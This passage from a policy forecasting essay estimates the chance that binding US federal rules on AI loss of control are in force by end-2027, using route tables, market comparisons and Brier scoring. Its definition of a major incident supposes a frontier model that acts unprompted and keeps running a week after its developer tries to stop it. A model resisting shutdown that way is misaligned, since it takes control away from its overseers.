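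The ruling on contracts would exclude a bipartisan Senate bill from October. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill as creating reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, and a company could avoid those by turning down the work. The government's framework for testing models under Executive Order 14409 is harder to classify. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system, but the administration hasn't published it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. The framework counts as a No unless a published text shows a duty and a penalty.

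Prediction markets, where people bet on events, often use different criteria. Kalshi's contract on AI regulation in 2026, reproduced in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, would pay out if Congress stopped Americans from using foreign chatbots. A trader on Manifold, which uses play money, bet against a different question largely because of what it excluded, including executive orders.

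The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* is a good model for forecasting questions. It covered AI laws passed by the end of 2025, listed what would and wouldn't count, and named a team to settle unclear cases.

### Breaking the forecast into routes

Three routes could produce a Yes under these rulings: a stand-alone statute, a provision in the annual defence or spending act, and an order or regulation under powers the executive already has. Each route has several steps, and its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

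Splitting a route into steps shows where it is likely to fail. The website 535.fyi (2026), which uses a statistical model to forecast Congress, gave one bill that had passed the House a 69% chance of getting 60 Senate votes if it reached the floor. But it gave the bill only a 12% chance of becoming law, mostly because the Senate might never take it up.

About 15% of bills get past committee, and about 21% of those become law. The chance that some committee approves a suitable bill in 2027 should be much higher than 15%, because any of several bills would count and the new Democratic chairs have promised to act. There is also a bill with Republican support, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced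 AI* (2026). A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was trying to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). A 70% chance of committee approval in 2027 seems reasonable.

The probability of the next step should be lower than the 21% base rate, because that figure covers two full years and includes many minor bills. Of the AI bills selected for Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), only the Take It Down Act had become law by mid-June. LawAI, a legal research group, called the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but noted that neither sponsor seemed to have party leaders' backing.

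A bargain is still possible. Before the election, LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argued that Republicans could override state laws only by offering Democratic senators some substantive AI policy in return. Democrats now need Republican votes, and pre-emption is the obvious thing for them to offer. The industry is also divided. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed letting the government block models that fail its tests, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block them. Even so, Trump would probably have to sign the bill, so a forecast of 10% is high enough.

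If a federal statute passes, it will probably mention loss of control, because Congress is likely to borrow from the state laws, which already cover it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same four measures recurring in state and foreign laws on frontier models. Timing is the bigger obstacle. The three state laws take effect between three months and about a year after signature, so a federal law signed in autumn 2027 could easily take effect too late.

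The best precedent for the defence act is the pre-emption proposal that Congress dropped from two large bills in 2025. Executive action is faster. The June directive on Anthropic's models shows that this administration will use existing powers against a developer when it is alarmed enough, but its concerns have mostly been about hackers and China.

The first figure in each cell of the table assumes no major new AI incident, and the second assumes one. All the figures are judgements, though some draw on the base rates and the delays in state laws.

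| Step | Statute | Defence or spending act | Executive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable draft gets serious backing | 70% / 90% | 30% / 50% | 50% / 70% |
| It becomes law, or the government issues it | 10% / 30% | 25% / 40% | 50% / 70% |
| It binds developers generally, with a penalty | 90% / 90% | 40% / 40% | 60% / 70% |
| It covers loss of control | 80% / 90% | 70% / 80% | 30% / 60% |
| It is in force on 31 December 2027 | 25% / 35% | 20% / 25% | 75% / 75% |

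Multiplying down each column gives the chance of each route.

| Route | No major incident | Major incident |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 1.3% | 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.35 = 7.7% |
| Defence or spending act | 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.4% | 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 1.6% |
| Executive action | 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 3.4% | 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 15.4% |

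### Combining the routes

The routes are not independent, because if Trump came to think that developers needed binding rules, he would be more likely both to sign a statute and to issue an order. The usual way to combine the routes, which is to multiply the chances that each one fails and subtract the result from 1, wrongly assumes that they are independent.

There is a way to avoid the assumption. The chance that at least one route succeeds can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest route, and it can't be higher than the sum of all three. Without a major incident, the limits are 3.4% and 5.1%. With one, they are 15.4% and 24.7%. If a major incident has a 15% chance of happening in time, the overall limits are:

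lower: (0.85 × 3.4%) + (0.15 × 15.4%) = 5.2%

upper: (0.85 × 5.1%) + (0.15 × 24.7%) = 8.0%

The routes probably overlap only in part, so an estimate about two-thirds of the way up is fair. That gives 7%.

The inputs are much less certain than those limits suggest. The three that matter most are whether the executive issues a binding duty, whether that duty covers loss of control, and whether a major incident happens. Lowering them to 30% / 45%, 20% / 40% and 10% gives an estimate of about 4%. Raising them to 80% / 95%, 45% / 75% and 25% gives 15%. The forecast is therefore 7%, with a range of 4% to 15%.

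The same table shows how much the wording matters. Changing "in force" to "signed or issued" removes the last row, and counting any safety duty removes the row on loss of control.

| Question | Limits | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 5% to 8% | 7% |
| Signed or issued by the deadline, even if not yet in force | 8% to 17% | 14% |
| Any safety duty, including duties aimed only at misuse | 13% to 17% | 16% |
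| Both changes | 18% to 31% | 26% |

Two people could tell a newspaper that the chance of "federal AI safety rules by 2028" is 7% and 26% and still agree about what is likely to happen, if they mean different things by the phrase.

### What a new incident would change

A disaster scenario with a 15% chance contributes 3.2 of the 7 percentage points in this forecast, or nearly half. The rest comes from other scenarios, so hearings and budget lines are still worth tracking.

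The scenario still needs a definition, or any bad news will seem to qualify. The incident counts only if, before 1 October 2027, a frontier model acting without instructions kills somebody, causes at least $1 billion in damage, or keeps running for a week after its developer tries to stop it. The Hugging Face breach wouldn't qualify. Lesser breaches are already common, and several in 2026 led to no binding federal duty.

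The 15% is a judgement, but the expert panel's forecasts give it a rough basis. The panel's median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happened, the panel gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a 15.5% chance by 2031, or about 3% a year. The forecast here uses a far lower threshold, which makes an incident more likely, but it excludes accidents and attacks in which the model did as it was told, which the panel counted.

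Forecasters may also be too cautious about anything that depends on AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. This summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 2026. If the chance of a major incident were 30% instead of 15%, the forecast would rise from 7% to about 10%.

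A disaster wouldn't make a rule certain, however. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, within sight of the Capitol, killing 67 people. Investigators found that existing aircraft tracking tools could have prevented the crash, but lawmakers didn't reach a bipartisan deal to require them until December 2026, nearly two years later (Carter, 2026, *Lawmakers strike bipartisan aviation safety deal after deadly DC midair crash*). The forecast chance of a rule in a year with a major AI incident is about 22%, and an incident in September 2027 should raise the forecast less than one in February would.

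### A forecast about belief

A law can pass for reasons unrelated to loss of control, so it helps to forecast what governments believe separately from what laws they pass. The Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. A good question to forecast is whether the report, if they publish it by 31 March 2027, will treat models acting outside their operators' control as a risk distinct from misuse.

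Gold reported a separate heading for "model control and accountability", which makes yes more likely, but the wording is vague. If we assume an 80% chance that they discuss models acting on their own, and an 80% chance that they keep any such discussion separate from attacks and theft, the estimate is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. Both 80% figures are judgements, and any estimate from 50% to 75% would be defensible.

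The forecast includes the words "if they publish it" because the White House may keep the report secret, and that shouldn't count as a No. If the report has a 60% chance of being published by the end of March, the chance that it is published by then and makes the distinction is only 38%.

The answer would be weaker evidence about the task force's leaders than about the advisers. On the evidence up to December, there was about a 30% chance that the leaders had become more worried about model control. If they had, the advisers might have a 75% chance of distinguishing control from cybersecurity. If they hadn't, the chance might be 60%, because some of the advisers will know the subject anyway. A report that made the distinction would raise the 30% to 35%, and one that treated control as part of cybersecurity would lower it to 21%.

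### What markets and panels expect

No market or panel has covered exactly the question above. The closest large forecast is *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without betting. It covers 2026, and both executive orders and measures on AI misuse count. Manifold has a copy of the question that people can trade on.

Another Metaculus question, listed in Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), is whether any federal law, regulation or order will mandate safety checks by January 2029. Metaculus' forecast had stood at 35% two months earlier. A stricter question, Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), is about a power to block models.

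Polymarket, where people bet real money, has a contract on an AI safety bill becoming law in 2026. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* (2026) records the contract's price in June, and Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* records its number of traders. Manifold's *Will the US implement testing and evaluation requirements for frontier AI models* has the most optimistic forecast.

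| What would count as Yes | Chance | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any general AI safety requirement, by statute or order, in 2026 (Metaculus) | 21% | July 2026 | 820 |
| The same (Manifold) | 26% | May 2026 | 34 |
| Mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 (Metaculus) | 25% | November 2025 | 108 |
| US government veto over frontier models before 2028 (Metaculus) | 10% | August 2025 | 72 |
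| AI safety bill signed in 2026 (Polymarket, from ClearMarket) | 9% | June 2026 | 597 traders |
| AI regulation becomes law in 2026 (Kalshi, from Solflare) | 32% | March 2026 | Not given |
| Testing and independent audits by 2028 (Manifold) | 82% | December 2025 | 6 |
| US, Britain or EU restricts a model's first release by 2028 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 25% | May to June 2026 | Expert panel |

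Most of these are most fairly compared with the 26% version of the forecast, which counts any safety duty, whatever its starting date. That figure is close to the larger Metaculus figures, although those forecasters had different deadlines and nearly all answered before the Hugging Face breach or the election. The 7% version is lower because its conditions are stricter.

The 82% should carry almost no weight, since six people trading play money set it. Real money doesn't guarantee a reliable price either. In May the Polymarket contract fell seven points in a day to 23%, on a page showing a trading volume of $151.51 (Orrery's *The market moved*). By early June it was at 9%. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) similarly warns that a small pool of unknown people sets the betting odds on congressional races.

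A small panel that discusses its reasons may be more useful than a prediction market with few traders. In *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, researchers gave six professional forecasters and five policy experts data on how past technologies had developed. The participants investigated the question, discussed it and made estimates, which the researchers combined. An analyst could do the same with the table of steps by asking five colleagues to fill it in separately before they see one another's figures.

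### How well such forecasts have done

Kalshi says that events its markets price at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). This is the company's own research and covers all kinds of events, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the markets are on AI laws.

Large crowds have forecast AI laws well so far. RAND's final forecast was a 1% chance of a federal law regulating AI systems by the end of 2025, and none passed. Metaculus forecasters also ended at 1% on a similar question. Good Judgment Open forecasters put a 3% chance on the Senate passing a block on state AI laws in the summer 2025 budget bill, and the Senate didn't pass one. By contrast, four traders in Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* still put a 34% chance on a safety law two weeks before the same year-end deadline.

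This record is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it appears. The RAND and Metaculus questions concerned nearly the same event, so they count more like one success than two. The answer to every question was also No, so someone who always predicts that Congress will do nothing would have scored just as well, but would fail to predict an important law when Congress did pass one.

AI models can now offer a cheap second opinion on a forecast, but its quality is disputed. The main test is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Dominus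 (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the market price they were given.

Filling in the table of steps requires conditional forecasts, such as whether a law would cover loss of control if it passed. AI models did significantly worse on these in a test about a year ago, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought the models still trailed the best humans. So a model's answer to the whole question is more useful than its answers to the separate steps.

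### What should move the estimate

The table shows how far each coming event should move the forecast. Each row starts from 7% and shows the effect of one event alone.

| Date | Event | Outcome that would raise the estimate, and its chance | New estimate | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | Federal funding runs out | The next funding law pays for tests of AI control (5%) | 8% | 7% |
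| December 2026 or January 2027 | European decision on formal proceedings | None | 7% | 7% |
| 1 January 2027 | New York and Illinois laws take effect | A court suspends one by the end of March (5%) | 8% | 7% |
| About 12 February 2027 | Task force's 120-day window ends | It recommends binding duties on model control (12%) | 14% | 6% |
| 30 June 2027 | New Congress has sat for six months | A committee has approved a bill that would qualify (40%) | 10% | 5% |
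| 30 September 2027 | Three months left | Congress or the executive has adopted a qualifying duty (8%) | 65% | 2% |

The funding date matters little because none of the known disputes is about AI control. The state laws will take effect on a date that is already known, so their start will provide no new information. If a court suspended one, the resulting gap might strengthen the case for a federal law.

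European proceedings would be important evidence about Europe, but their effect on US policy is uncertain. They might lead American companies to want a single federal standard, or they might make the White House want to defend those companies from regulators.

In each row, the possible estimates after the event, weighted by their chances, should average out to the present estimate. For the task force, the average is (0.12 × 14%) + (0.88 × 6%), or about 7%. If it were 10%, the forecaster would already believe the chance was 10% and should give that as the present estimate.

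The rows can't just be added together, because a committee might copy its bill from the task force's recommendations. The estimate should also fall as time passes and nothing happens. A forecaster who still says 7% in October 2027, when no bill is moving and no order has been drafted, has in effect become more optimistic.

### Scoring the forecast and learning from it

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If no qualifying rule is in force at the end of 2027, the 7% forecast scores 0.07², or 0.0049. If one is in force, it scores (0.07 − 1)², or 0.8649. The RAND crowd's 1% scored 0.0001 and the four Manifold traders' 34% scored 0.1156. Some sites add the scores for Yes and No together, which doubles every figure.

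The score rewards people for stating what they believe. If the true chance is 7% on each of 100 questions, about seven of the events will happen.

| Forecast given every time | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | (0.93 × 0) + (0.07 × 1) = 0.0700 |
| 7% | (0.93 × 0.0049) + (0.07 × 0.8649) = 0.0651 |
| 20% | (0.93 × 0.04) + (0.07 × 0.64) = 0.0820 |

The honest forecaster scores only slightly better, and over one or two questions luck would decide who came out ahead. Scores from different sets of questions also can't be compared. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, the best AI model of October 2025 scored 0.101 on a broad mixture of events. Someone who gave every bill in Congress a 2% chance of becoming law would get a better score, about 0.02, without knowing anything about any of them. The forecaster's score should be compared with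 the score from using the base rate alone on the same questions.

A forecaster learns very little from a single question about December 2027, and has to wait until then to learn it. The events in the calendar are more useful because each has its own probability and an earlier date. Smaller questions also help, such as whether a named senator will sponsor a containment bill by June. After 20 or 30 of these have been settled, the forecaster can check whether events given about a 10% chance happened about a tenth of the time. This check is rough, since 20 events with a true chance of 10% would all fail to happen 12% of the time.

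When a forecast goes wrong, the record should show why. The forecaster may have been right that Congress would pass a bill but wrong about when it would take effect. The question's wording may have covered something nobody had in mind. Or the reasoning may have been sound and an unlikely event happened anyway, as it should in about one in fourteen forecasts of 7%. Forecasters can use that last explanation to excuse every miss, so it helps to write down the reasons for a forecast before the outcome is known.

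One automated trader on Manifold did this well in May. It raised its estimate of the chance of a federal AI safety requirement in 2026 from 12% to 45% after the White House said it was studying a system for vetting models, and it published its reasons. It also said it would go back towards 25% if the study was shelved by September with no successor. The order that Trump signed in June relied on voluntary access, and Metaculus listed "Watered down EO" among the factors lowering its own forecast. The trader had treated a study as if it were nearly a rule, but because it published its reasoning, anyone can see why it raised its forecast by 33 points.
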